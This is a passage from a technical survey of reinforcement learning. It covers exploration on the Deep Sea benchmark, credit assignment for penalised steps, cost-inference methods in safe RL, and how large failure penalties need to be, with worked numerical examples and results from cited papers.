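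Osband and colleagues found a way to draw plausible value functions at random with little computation. Their method adds random noise to the recorded rewards and fits the value function to the altered data. If the agent has taken an action thousands of times, the noise averages out. If it has taken the action only once, the noise remains and also affects the estimated values of the earlier steps that lead there. The agent has to keep the same draw for the whole run. Suppose half the draws favour the penalised route, which takes four steps to cross. A robot that draws once per run crosses in half of its runs, but one that draws again before each step crosses in only one run out of 16, no better than a robot that tosses a coin at each step. A 1998 algorithm by Dearden and colleagues made a new draw at every step, and Osband and colleagues say this is why it did not explore deeply.

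Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, combine the two approaches. They make several estimates, each with its own random noise, and act on the highest. If the estimates are independent and each has an even chance of being too high, the highest of five has a 97% chance of being too high.

With neural networks, fitting a new value function before every run takes a lot of computation. *Bootstrapped* ensembles avoid this by training several networks in parallel, each on its own random resample of the data, and choosing one at random for each run. But resampling alone fails on a penalised route. If a robot has taken the first step ten times and retreated each time, every resample contains the same penalties and retreats, so all the networks learn to avoid the step. A later version therefore adds a second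 network with fixed random weights to each trained network, so that the ensemble's estimates differ wherever there are no data.

A planner can use the same uncertainty. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, chooses a move by building a tree of possible continuations and averaging their values. Oren and colleagues store an uncertainty next to each value in the tree and pass both back to the root, so the search can look for sequences of moves that lead somewhere unknown. They also gave ordinary AlphaZero the true rules of movement in Deep Sea, but it succeeded only once, on the smallest grid, in a run where the first batch of data happened to contain a path to the goal. An agent can therefore know how each move changes the state and still fail because it doesn't know which distant state is worth reaching.

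### How well these methods do on Deep Sea

Early results showed that the exponential growth was avoidable. In 2017, Osband and colleagues ran their noise method on grids of up to 50 by 50, using value functions built from a limited set of features, and the number of runs it needed grew roughly as N². Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) then included Deep Sea in a standard set of tests, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, with sizes from 10 to 50 and 10,000 runs for each. They tested three neural-network learners, and only the bootstrapped ensemble coped with the larger grids. The other two were DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, and A2C, which adjusts action probabilities directly.

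Oren and colleagues also tested grids of up to 50 by 50, with five repeats for each size. A version of their agent that estimated uncertainty but did not use it in a search solved the size 40 grid in only two of the five repeats and the size 50 grid in none. The agent with the search needed clearly fewer steps, and it also solved a harder variant of the size 50 grid, in which the reward at the goal varies randomly around 1 and a misleading reward in the opposite corner varies around 0.

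The newest comparison is by Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*. The method uses a single network and mixes invented experiences into its training data. Each has a random state, a random action and a reward drawn evenly between 0 and 1. In cells that the agent has never visited, the invented rewards are all the network has to go on, so it expects something good there. The agent draws a new set before each run and keeps its network fixed until the run ends. The results for N = 20, with ten repeats for each learner, were:

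| Learner | Runs until it reliably follows the best policy |
|---|---|
| Invented experiences, one network | 602 (± 104) |
| Bootstrapped ensemble of 20 networks with fixed random partners | 5,210 (± 604) |
| DQN | Not within 10,000, in any repeat |
| The same method without invented experiences | Not within 10,000, in any repeat |

The last row shows that resampling past data isn't enough when the data contain no reward. Vashishtha also had to keep the invented experiences from losing influence too early. If their weight fell with the number of real steps, thousands of steps without reward would outweigh them before the agent reached the goal. The method therefore reduces their weight according to how much real outcomes differ from the predictions. It needed 1,925 runs for N = 50, and the number of runs grew roughly as N^1.45 between N = 10 and N = 50.

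These figures come from a single author and one implementation, and the method requires the designer to know the range of possible rewards. The theoretical minimum, for an agent that knew the layout, is about 10 runs on average for N = 20 and about 26 for N = 50. The network takes 57 times as long for N = 20 and 75 times as long for N = 50.

In 2026, Osband proposed a different rule for when an agent should depart from its standing policy. The agent tries an action only if the expected improvement, multiplied by how unusual the action is under that policy, exceeds a fixed threshold. On a version of Deep Sea that stores a separate estimate for every cell, this rule lost less reward over 1,000 runs than posterior sampling, the Thompson-style method that draws a whole model of the environment before each run. In the simpler setting of single choices with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent stops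 trying new options once the best known one is worth more than about 0.86, so an agent with a mediocre safe option would keep looking for a better one.

An agent can reach the goal once without learning to reach it reliably. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) measures these two outcomes separately, with 15 repeats at each of three grid sizes and about 12,000 runs in each repeat. At size 14, A2C reached the goal in 12 of the 15 repeats, but its success rate in the final part of training was zero. An agent choosing each action by coin toss would have reached the goal in about half of the repeats, so many of A2C's discoveries may have been luck.

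Deep Sea tests persistence much more than willingness to accept penalties. The penalties on the way to the chest total 0.01, a hundredth of the treasure, and Oren and colleagues call them negligible next to the goal reward. From the junction, the safe area is worth 16.3, and the four penalties reduce that by 3.7, nearly a quarter. A learner optimistic enough to accept a penalty of 0.01 might still give up at the junction. The Deep Sea results are good evidence that these methods can get through a long stretch without reward, but weaker evidence that they can get through a heavily penalised one.

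### When the chest may hold a bomb

Most later versions of Deep Sea leave out the bomb. Osband and colleagues dropped it after their first experiments to save computing time, because the cases with treasure determined the learning times. They measured performance by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. An agent that never finds the treasure loses 0.99 in every run, while one that sets off the bomb loses about 1 once and then avoids it. The bomb therefore adds little to regret, although a single explosion may destroy a real robot.

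The agent can't find out whether the chest holds treasure or a bomb without opening it. The penalties on the way there are the same in either case, so incurring them gives the agent no information about which it will find. An agent that is good at deep exploration therefore sets off a bomb as efficiently as it finds treasure. On a grid of size 50, an agent that moves at random has about one chance in a hundred billion of reaching the bomb in 10,000 runs, while an optimistic agent reaches it within 50 runs. This difference illustrates the warning in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that exploration with a coherent plan could do more harm than random moves.

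Whether opening the chest is worth the risk depends on how often the agent will benefit. Suppose it knows the way, and treasure and bomb are equally likely. Over K runs, the agent gains 0.99K if the chest holds treasure and loses 1.01 once if it holds a bomb, so opening the chest is better on average if K is at least 2. If the bomb's penalty is 1,000 instead of 1, K must be at least 1,011.

Optimistic and randomised-value methods omit this comparison. An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise, so it opens the chest whether the bomb's penalty is 1 or 1,000. An agent that samples a plausible value function goes for the chest in about half of its runs, regardless of the penalty, because a sample with treasure contains no bomb. Osband's method of valuing exploration, in its basic form, also omits the comparison, since expected improvement counts how far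 an outcome may exceed the current best but ignores how far it may fall short.

Some research removes the task reward and scores an agent by how much of the environment it visits. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which bases its bonus on the prediction errors of an ensemble, reports that its agent visited every state of Deep Sea, even on the larger grids. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses the same kind of test on a 50 by 50 grid, a maze and a simulated running robot. Full coverage is a fair measure of whether a method can find new states, but if one of those states is deadly, the agent has to enter it to get a perfect score.

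The obvious correction is to subtract the uncertainty instead of adding it. Oren and colleagues note that their search can do this, and they suggest it for learning from a fixed set of data, where overestimated values are the main worry. An agent that explores this way avoids the bomb but also never finds the treasure. At the junction it settles for A, because the safe area is as unknown to it as an accident would be.

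A single bonus or deduction for uncertainty treats not knowing the reward and not knowing the harm as the same thing. Keeping cost separate from reward lets the agent be optimistic about reward and cautious about cost, as in the ORAC algorithm, which puts a limit on cost. Other methods let the agent explore freely, but only among states they can certify as safe. Both approaches need knowledge about the harm from a source other than the penalised steps, such as a model, earlier data or a person who already knows what those steps lead to.

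## How later safety is credited to earlier penalised steps

Suppose the robot at the junction has crossed the rough floor once and found the safe area. It must still learn that the penalised steps led to the rewards there. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*.

### One step per crossing

Basic Q-learning updates its estimate for an action as soon as the agent has taken it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

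The target is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards that target. When α is 1, the target replaces the old estimate.

Say that an operator walks the robot across several times, so that it can't turn back. The discount factor is 0.95, the learning rate is 1 and all estimates start at 0. After the first crossing, the robot stays in the safe area long enough to learn that it is worth 20. (Getting within 1% of that takes about 90 steps.) Its estimates for the four penalised steps then develop like this:

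| After crossing | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 | −2.9 | −2.9 | 16.1 | 18.0 |
| 4 | −3.7 | 14.3 | 16.1 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 16.1 | 18.0 |

The value of the safe area moves back one step per crossing, while each penalty immediately lowers the estimate for its own step. After the fourth crossing, the estimate for the first step is −3.7, the discounted sum of all four penalties without any of the safe area's value. After the fifth crossing, it is 12.6, the true value.

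A robot that is free to turn back needs many more tries to correct its estimates. On its first crossing, it didn't yet know the value of the safe area, so its estimate for the fourth step is still −1, compared with 9.5 for turning back. If it goes against its preference for turning back only 5% of the time, the second crossing takes about 160,000 tries, just as the first did. After that, it takes another 8,000 tries on average to correct the third step, 400 for the second and 20 for the first. The total is 168,420 tries after the robot first reached the safe area.

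Many programs avoid most of this delay by storing past steps and updating on them repeatedly. If the robot replays one stored crossing backwards, from the safe area to the junction, all four estimates are correct after one pass.

A learning rate of 1 works only because nothing at the rough floor is random. With noisy rewards, the estimates would jump after every outcome, so designers use a lower rate. Suppose the rate is 0.1 and the robot already knows the value of the safe area but starts with its other estimates at 0. After ten guided crossings, the estimate for the first step is −0.8, which includes 65% of that step's penalty but only about 1% of the safe area's value. The estimate takes 57 crossings to exceed 10, the value of A.

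In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that one-step methods can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. Whether this happens depends on the learning rate. With a constant rate of 0.1, half of the safe area's value reaches the first step of a 20-step crossing after about 200 crossings. If each estimate is instead the average of all its past targets, this takes more than a hundred million crossings.

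### Looking further ahead

A *multi-step return* adds up several actual rewards before it relies on an estimate:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

When n = 4 and the safe area's value is known, one crossing is enough to give the first step its true value of −3.7 + 0.8145 × 20 = 12.6. When n = 2, this takes two crossings.

*Eligibility traces* mix returns of all lengths, so the designer doesn't have to choose one n. The learner keeps a number for each action, called its trace. The trace is 1 when the agent takes the action and then shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Whenever a reward or a new state differs from what the learner predicted, it corrects the estimates of all recent actions in proportion to their traces. With the safe area valued at 20, the other estimates at 0 and a learning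 rate of 1, a single crossing gives the first step these estimates:

| λ | Estimate for the first step |
|---|---|
| 0 (one-step learning) | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 12.6 |

At λ = 1, the method amounts to using the *Monte Carlo return*, the actual sum of discounted rewards until the run ends. It doesn't depend on any other estimate, so wrong starting values can't bias it, but it varies from run to run as much as the outcomes do. On version B, returns have a standard deviation of 17.7 around their average of 8.4. The robot needs about 490 runs on B to reduce the standard error of its average to half the gap between B and A.

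Longer returns also depend on what the robot did after the first step, including its mistakes. Suppose that after each of the first three penalised steps it tosses a coin to decide whether to go on. The average return after taking the first step is then 7.9, so a learner that uses Monte Carlo returns ranks the step below A. That ranking is wrong for a robot that always goes on, although it is correct for one that tosses coins. One-step Q-learning avoids the error because its target uses the estimated value of the best next action, even if the robot chose another one.

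One fix, used in Watkins's version of Q-learning with eligibility traces, is to reset the traces whenever the agent takes an action other than the one it currently rates highest. When the robot first crosses by accident, every step is such an action, so the traces never last beyond one step and value again moves back only one step per crossing.

### Redistributing the return

Arjona-Medina and colleagues developed RUDDER, a method that changes the rewards instead of the way the learner sums them. A neural network processes a completed run step by step and predicts the run's total return at each point. RUDDER then gives each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction. A step that makes a good outcome more likely gets credit immediately, even if the original reward comes much later.

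Take runs of 40 steps at the junction without discounting. Crossing returns 32 and A returns 20. A robot that tosses a coin at the junction and after each of the first three penalised steps can expect 19.5 at the start. With each penalised step it completes, its expected total changes to 19, 20, 23.5 and finally 32. If the predictions are accurate, the new rewards for the four steps are:

| | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
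|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Redistributed reward | −0.5 | +1 | +3.5 | +8.5 |

The initial 19.5 is the same for every run, so it doesn't affect any choice. The first step still has a negative reward, because a robot that chooses by coin toss usually gives up later. But with the other three rewards, it learns to keep going once it has started. When it always does so, its expected total after the first step is 32, and that step's reward is +6.

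Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal, as long as each run's total return stays the same. With an ideal redistribution, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the learner only has to average immediate rewards. They report that, on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than both eligibility traces and reward shaping, which usually adds a fixed bonus for progress.

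If RUDDER's prediction model is poor, it assigns credit to the wrong steps, which slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. One cause is what the paper calls "explaining away". In the safe area, the robot's position alone indicates a high return, so the model may learn to rely on the position and give no credit to the steps that led there. The model also needs successful crossings to train on, and a cautious learner has almost none. Redistribution can therefore speed up learning only after exploration has produced some.

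### Credit for costs

If harm counts as a separate cost, the learner usually trains a second critic to estimate future cost. For the four penalised steps at the junction, the correct estimates are 3.7, 2.9, 2.0 and 1, followed by 0 in the safe area. The penalised route's expected cost of 3.7 is lower than B's 8.4 but higher than A's, which is 0, so only the reward can justify choosing the penalised route over a safe alternative such as A.

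Estimates of future cost spread backwards as estimates of reward do, but slowly when costs are rare. A critic trained on 100 steps of B without a failure still estimates B's future cost as 0. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) argues that predicting the sum of future costs raises variance and slows learning, so it trains a classifier to predict whether any violation will follow an action. This is simpler and suits constraints that the agent must never break. But if the rough floor counts as a violation, the classifier gives the first penalised step the same label as a step into permanent danger.

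A cost budget in a CMDP applies to the average over runs, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee that each run stays below the limit. Suppose a robot crosses ten times under a budget of 5. Nine crossings each incur a cost of 4, and on the tenth the robot gets stuck and incurs a cost of 14. The average is exactly 5, so the policy meets its budget although one run went far over it. If the average rises slightly above 5, the Lagrange multiplier rises too, which increases the penalty on every unit of cost, including those from the nine acceptable crossings.

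Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, argue that this averaging prevents such methods from assigning credit properly for a broken limit. They add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalise only runs that exceed the limit. If D is the total cost of a run, c_max the limit and w the weight of the penalty, the run scores

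$$\tilde{R} = \begin{cases} \sum_t \gamma^t r_t & \text{if } D \le c_{\max} \\ \sum_t \gamma^t r_t - wD & \text{if } D > c_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Under a limit of 5, the nine ordinary crossings now lose nothing, while the tenth loses 14w. The critic can also learn that the same patch of floor is harmless at an accumulated cost of 1 and serious at 5. Without the accumulated cost, these two situations would look identical to the learner. (Subtracting the accumulated cost from the limit also tells the robot how much more it can afford.)

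The robot receives the penalty for all its costs so far at the step that exceeds the limit, and after that it receives a penalty for each new cost. With a limit of 3 at the junction, the first three penalised steps carry no such penalty, and the fourth, which is the last before the safe area, carries a penalty of 4w. If the penalised steps count only as costs, the route has a return of 16.3, so A becomes the better choice once w is above about 1.6.

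Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on an 8-by-8 grid with pits, each of which carries a penalty of between 1 and 1.5. A short path to the goal crosses several pits, and a safe path goes the long way round. The expected total penalty was limited to 2, so a robot can cross at most about one pit per run. Both versions of their method met the limit after about 1,000 runs. One of them also uses a critic to predict future penalties, and accepts only actions that keep the sum of past and predicted penalties within the limit. Of the two competing constrained methods, one ended with more than twice the permitted penalty, and the other learned more slowly and also failed to meet the limit. The results are averages of five repeats. The designer may have to tune the penalty weight for each new task.

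*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) tracks the worst violation so far instead of the accumulated cost, and adds a cost only when a new violation exceeds that maximum. Four violations of size 1 then have a total cost of 1, all of it incurred on the first step. This keeps the total cost of a temporary violation low, but a robot that stays on the rough floor forever incurs the same total as one that leaves it.

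SafeDiSTL is for teams of robots with a shared constraint, such as several robots carrying one load past an obstacle. It divides each cost among the robots according to how strongly each one's actions affect the violation, calculated over the whole run. Zheng and colleagues report that it achieved 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe successes as constrained baselines in transport tasks. However, the shares depend on the size of each robot's effect, not its direction. A robot that steers the load away from the obstacle may therefore receive as large a share as one that pushes it closer.

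### Blame from labels on whole runs

All these methods need a cost for each step, but a person watching a robot can often say whether a run was acceptable and still be unable to assign a cost to every movement. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026; method first presented in 2025) infers costs for individual steps from such judgements. It gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. A fixed cost for time spent outside the lane would penalise this manoeuvre, while a person judging the whole drive might accept it.

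TraCeS trains a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run from step to step. For each step, the network outputs a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable:

$$\hat{P}(\text{no violation}) = \prod_t \hat{p}_t, \qquad \tilde{c}_t = -\log \hat{p}_t$$

Suppose the factors for four steps are 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98. The estimated probability that the run is acceptable is 48%, and the costs are 0.01, 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02, so nearly all the cost comes from the third step. An ordinary constrained learner can then use these costs. If at least 90% of runs should be acceptable, the cost budget is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This budget is cautious because the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. The policy and the cost critic also receive the network's summary, which plays a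 similar role to accumulated cost. To reduce labelling, TraCeS requests labels only for the runs whose predicted cost is most uncertain.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. Its average cost stayed below the limit on all eight tasks in their main comparison. A simpler estimator, which also had to learn both the costs and the limit, stayed below it on three of the eight and used more labelled runs on every task. A standard method trained on the true costs exceeded the limit on three. TraCeS gave up some reward to stay below the limit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it earned about a fifth less than the method trained on the true costs.

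The labels in these tests were less sparse than the idea suggests. In the tasks with 1,000-step runs, the network received a label every 20 steps, so it could narrow a violation to a 20-step window. With a single label at the end of each run, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, and on HalfCheetah it was 50.8. A small study with a human annotator used 100 labelled runs of HalfCheetah for each of three repeats. The trained robot stayed upright in 67% of test runs, compared with 50% for the best competing method, but each figure comes from only 30 runs. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can violate the constraint during training.

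*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) applies RUDDER's idea to costs. The learner works from a fixed set of recorded runs, and a monitor stops each unsafe run at its first violation. At each step, a network predicts whether the run will end in a violation, and the step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the prediction goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 before the violation, the four steps receive costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The cost critic therefore gets a signal well before the violation. When the critic learned only from the label at the end of each run, its estimates stayed near zero even when the agent was close to other vehicles.

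Gelo and colleagues report roughly a fivefold reduction in violations, with no statistically significant loss of reward, on simulated motorway driving and a robot arm that had to avoid a hazard. They also prove that redistribution preserves the set of policies that meet the budget when costs are summed without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, a cost of 1 on the twentieth step counts as 0.38, but it counts as 0.64 if the network spreads it evenly over the 20 steps. A discounted budget could therefore exclude a policy that it allowed before redistribution.

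Constraints can also be written in ordinary language. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model to match runs with the written rules they break and to divide the blame among the earlier steps. In one rule, an agent has ten health points, loses three whenever it touches lava, and must not die, so the fourth touch breaks the rule. Agents trained on the model's costs had up to four times fewer violations than agents trained on the true cost, which appeared only when the rule was broken. When Dong and colleagues removed the part that assigns costs to earlier steps, most results fell to about the level of those with the true cost. This suggests that earlier feedback caused most of the improvement.

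### Violations that lead to safety

Blame shows which steps tend to come before a bad outcome. To credit a penalised route, a learner also needs to know what would have happened otherwise. Compare two runs of 100 steps that both begin with four violations of size 1. In the first, the robot then reaches the safe area. In the second, it keeps committing violations until the end. The methods score these runs as follows:

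| What the method measures | Run that reaches safety | Run that continues in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted future cost at the first step | 3.7 | 19.9 |
| Penalty for exceeding a limit of 5 (Jiang and colleagues) | 0 | 100w |
| Whether any violation follows (*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*) | Yes | Yes |
| Worst violation (Zheng and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Label when a monitor stops at the first violation (Gelo and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |

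An ordinary cost critic clearly distinguishes the two runs if it has been trained on enough data about what follows the violations and doesn't overestimate the risk. The penalty for exceeding a limit also distinguishes them, but only because the first run happens to stay below the limit. If the crossing took six steps, this method would penalise it too, even if it were the only way out of danger.

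TraCeS can separate the runs if the person labelling them accepts the first and rejects the second. The network then learns that the crossing is acceptable, as with the car and the pothole. But TraCeS assumes that later actions can't undo a violation, and none of its factors can exceed 1, so the estimated probability that a run is acceptable can't rise during the run. If the labeller rejects the run at the first penalised step, reaching the safe area earns no credit. The model by Dong and colleagues has a similar limitation because its step costs are always positive. It can allow temporary harm only if the written rule does.

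The method by Gelo and colleagues can in principle assign a negative cost to a step that lowers the predicted chance of a violation. This could reward a driver for moving away from danger before an accident. But they caution that the associations it learns are "statistical, not causal". Hard braking often comes just before a collision, so the method may assign a high cost to braking even when it made the collision less likely.

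Comparing short stretches of behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a method that learns partly from pairs of equal-length segments, with the safer one labelled. If the segments are four steps long, a robot waiting in the corridor looks safer than one crossing the rough floor. The segments would have to be long enough to include the forklift or the safe area.

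Stopping a run at the first violation removes the information about what happens afterwards. This is a sensible precaution with a real robot, but if the rough floor counts as a violation, every recorded crossing ends after one step and the safe area never appears in the data. In a simulator, designers can let the run continue so that the cost critic can learn which violations end and which do not.

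## Setting penalties that do not close off the safe route

A designer also has to decide how large each penalty should be. At the junction, the penalty for failing on version B is 50. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalised route has a higher return than B only if this failure penalty is above about 25, and version A has a higher return than B only if the failure penalty is above about 40. If the failure penalty were 20, a robot that maximises its return would take B and eventually fail.

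### How large a failure penalty has to be

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a penalty for failure guarantees safe behaviour if it exceeds a finite threshold. In the paper's setting, failure ends the run and subtracts a single penalty p. When p is above the threshold, every policy with the highest return stays in the feasible set, where the agent can still avoid failure for ever, and earns as much as any safe policy can. Raising p further does no harm in theory, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

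The proof compares states inside and outside the feasible set. Outside it, failure is certain, so a larger penalty lowers the value of every state. Inside it, a safe policy exists, and its value doesn't depend on the penalty. Once p is large enough, leaving the feasible set is always worse than staying. In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

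Here T is the longest time failure can take once it is unavoidable, and R_out is the highest reward per step outside the feasible set. R_leave is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the set, and R_stay is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the set under the best safe policy.

One of their examples contains a penalised route. A robot stands at the edge of a shelf. Driving to the far end takes 5 units of time and carries a penalty of 1 per unit, and after that the robot neither gains nor loses anything. If it drives off the edge instead, it receives a reward of 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. A time constant τ sets the discounting, with γ = e^(−1/τ) per unit of time. If τ is 1 and the fall takes 1 unit, driving to the far end is worth −0.99 and falling is worth 0.63 − 0.37p, so the robot stays on the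 shelf if p is above 4.4. Their formula gives these thresholds for other cases:

| Duration of the fall | Time constant τ | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 39 |
| 5 | 1 | 295 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 59 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.4 |

The penalty has to grow exponentially with the ratio of the fall's duration to τ, because a short-sighted agent gives little weight to a late failure. Increasing τ lowers the threshold only up to a point. The threshold is higher at τ = 10 than at τ = 1, because the agent also gives more weight to the penalties on the way to the far end. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable, which shortens the delay.

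In their satellite simulation, the threshold depends on the task reward. The satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for resting at the target position, any penalty above 0 is enough. If the satellite also receives the reward for flying past the target at speed, the penalty has to be 111, because some of the rewarded states lead to failure. With a penalty on high speed and thrust instead, the failure penalty has to be 136, because some safe states then look worse than failing.

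Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a simpler condition. An engineer lists the unsafe states but need not know which other states lead to them inevitably. In the modified problem, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and incurs a cost C at every step. If failure follows within H steps of becoming unavoidable, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one when

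$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the most an unsafe action can earn, which is r_max per step for H steps and then −C per step for ever, with the least a safe action can earn, which is r_min per step for ever. With the junction's ordinary rewards, which lie between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.95, C must be above 1.6 if H is 5, 2.3 if H is 10 and 25 if H is 50. Since the agent incurs C at every step, a value of 1.6 is equivalent to a single penalty of about 32.

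The algorithm by Thomas and colleagues recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards in its data, so the designer doesn't have to tune it. The designer still has to choose how many steps ahead the algorithm predicts (10 in their experiments).

Both theorems assume that the agent's actions have predictable effects and that there is an upper limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take to happen. Version B fails at random and can run for any number of steps before it does, so neither theorem covers it. Its threshold of 25 comes from a direct calculation.

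Massiani and colleagues also warn that their analysis no longer holds when a neural network estimates the values, because changing its estimate for one state can change its estimates for others. Very large penalties can lead to poor exploration or numerical problems. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though theory sets no upper limit on the penalty.

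A fixed penalty is also a poor way to allow a small amount of risk. In another of their examples, an agent can either stay safe and earn nothing, or earn 1 and then fail. The constraint allows a 10% probability of failure. The agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failing gives the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose 10%. A designer who wants to allow some risk needs a cost budget.

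### When the same penalty covers a brief violation

On the shelf, raising the failure penalty makes the penalised drive to the far end more attractive relative to the fall, because the drive never incurs the failure penalty. This changes if the designer uses one signal for everything undesirable. Suppose a sensor reports "unsafe" both when the robot is on the rough floor and when it fails on version B, and each report subtracts the same amount from the reward.

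The earlier condition on the discount factor, with k penalised steps, a later reward s and an alternative reward b, also gives the largest penalty per step at which the robot still crosses:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{s\,\gamma^k - b}{1-\gamma^k}$$

With version A as the alternative, the limit is (0.8145 − 0.5)/0.1855, or about 1.7, and above it the robot takes A. The limit rises to about 11.7 with a discount factor of 0.99, but falls to about 0.5 if the crossing takes eight steps with a discount factor of 0.95.

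The routes then have these values at a discount factor of 0.95:

| Shared penalty | Penalised route | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 10 | 16.6 |
| 10 | −20.8 | 10 | 15.1 |
| 50 | −169 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | −3,694 | 10 | −151 |

B is the best route until the shared penalty reaches about 40, and A is the best above that. No shared penalty makes the crossing the best of the three, because the crossing incurs the penalty four times for certain, while B incurs it once, usually much later. A designer who sees the robot fail on B and raises the penalty will therefore eventually get a safe robot, but it will take A rather than the crossing.

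Separate penalties solve this problem. Penalties of 1 for each step on the rough floor and 50 for a failure rank the routes correctly. The failure penalty needed still depends on the floor penalty. If the floor penalty rises from 1 to 1.5, the failure penalty needed to make the penalised route better than B rises from about 25 to about 36.

The theorems don't help if the engineer lists the wrong states as failures. If the rough floor is listed as unsafe, the construction by Thomas and colleagues treats the robot's first step onto it as permanent, so the safe area beyond doesn't count. Massiani and colleagues note that their result extends to failures that the system can leave, provided the penalty is large enough to outweigh any reward available afterwards. By design, such a penalty rules out every route through a violation whenever a route without one exists. In both cases the robot would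 take A, the best policy that never touches the rough floor. To keep the penalised route open, the engineer has to list only states that do lasting harm.

### A low and a high penalty in practice

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalties of 1 and 1,000 for each step that ended outside the safe set. The learner was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, although the lane allows only 1.8. In the other, a quadrotor flies a vertical loop that rises above a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each agent ten times and tested it on 1,000 runs each time. The table also includes their own method, which corrects any action that would stop a learned backup policy from returning the system to safety:

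| Task and learner | Runs without a violation | Tracking error | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Vehicle, penalty 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | None |
| Vehicle, their method | 100% | 0.53 m | None |
| Quadrotor, penalty 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Quadrotor, penalty 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |
| Quadrotor, their method | 100% | 0.59 m | None |

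The low penalty was too small, given the vehicle's reward function, to keep the vehicle in the lane. When the path is at its widest, a vehicle at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres from the path, and the reward function subtracts about 7.6 per step for that distance. The penalty for leaving the lane is only 1 per step, so a vehicle that maximises its return will leave.

The high penalty made the vehicle safe but doubled its tracking error. The method by Yun and colleagues was equally safe with an error of 0.53 metres, so safety did not require losing that much accuracy. One likely reason for the larger error is that each mistake during random exploration near the edge of the lane incurs a penalty of 1,000, so the agent learns to keep a wide margin. For the quadrotor, the high penalty increased the error only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

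A violation doesn't lead to lasting safety in either task, so the experiment shows that a large penalty can make an agent too cautious but doesn't test whether it stops the agent from taking a penalised route to safety. Yun and colleagues also report no results for penalties between 1 and 1,000, and a moderate one might have worked better for the vehicle.

### Changing the rewards without changing the best policy

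Designers often add rewards for progress to speed up learning, and these can change which policy is best. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each step from s to s′

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run, almost all of these terms cancel:

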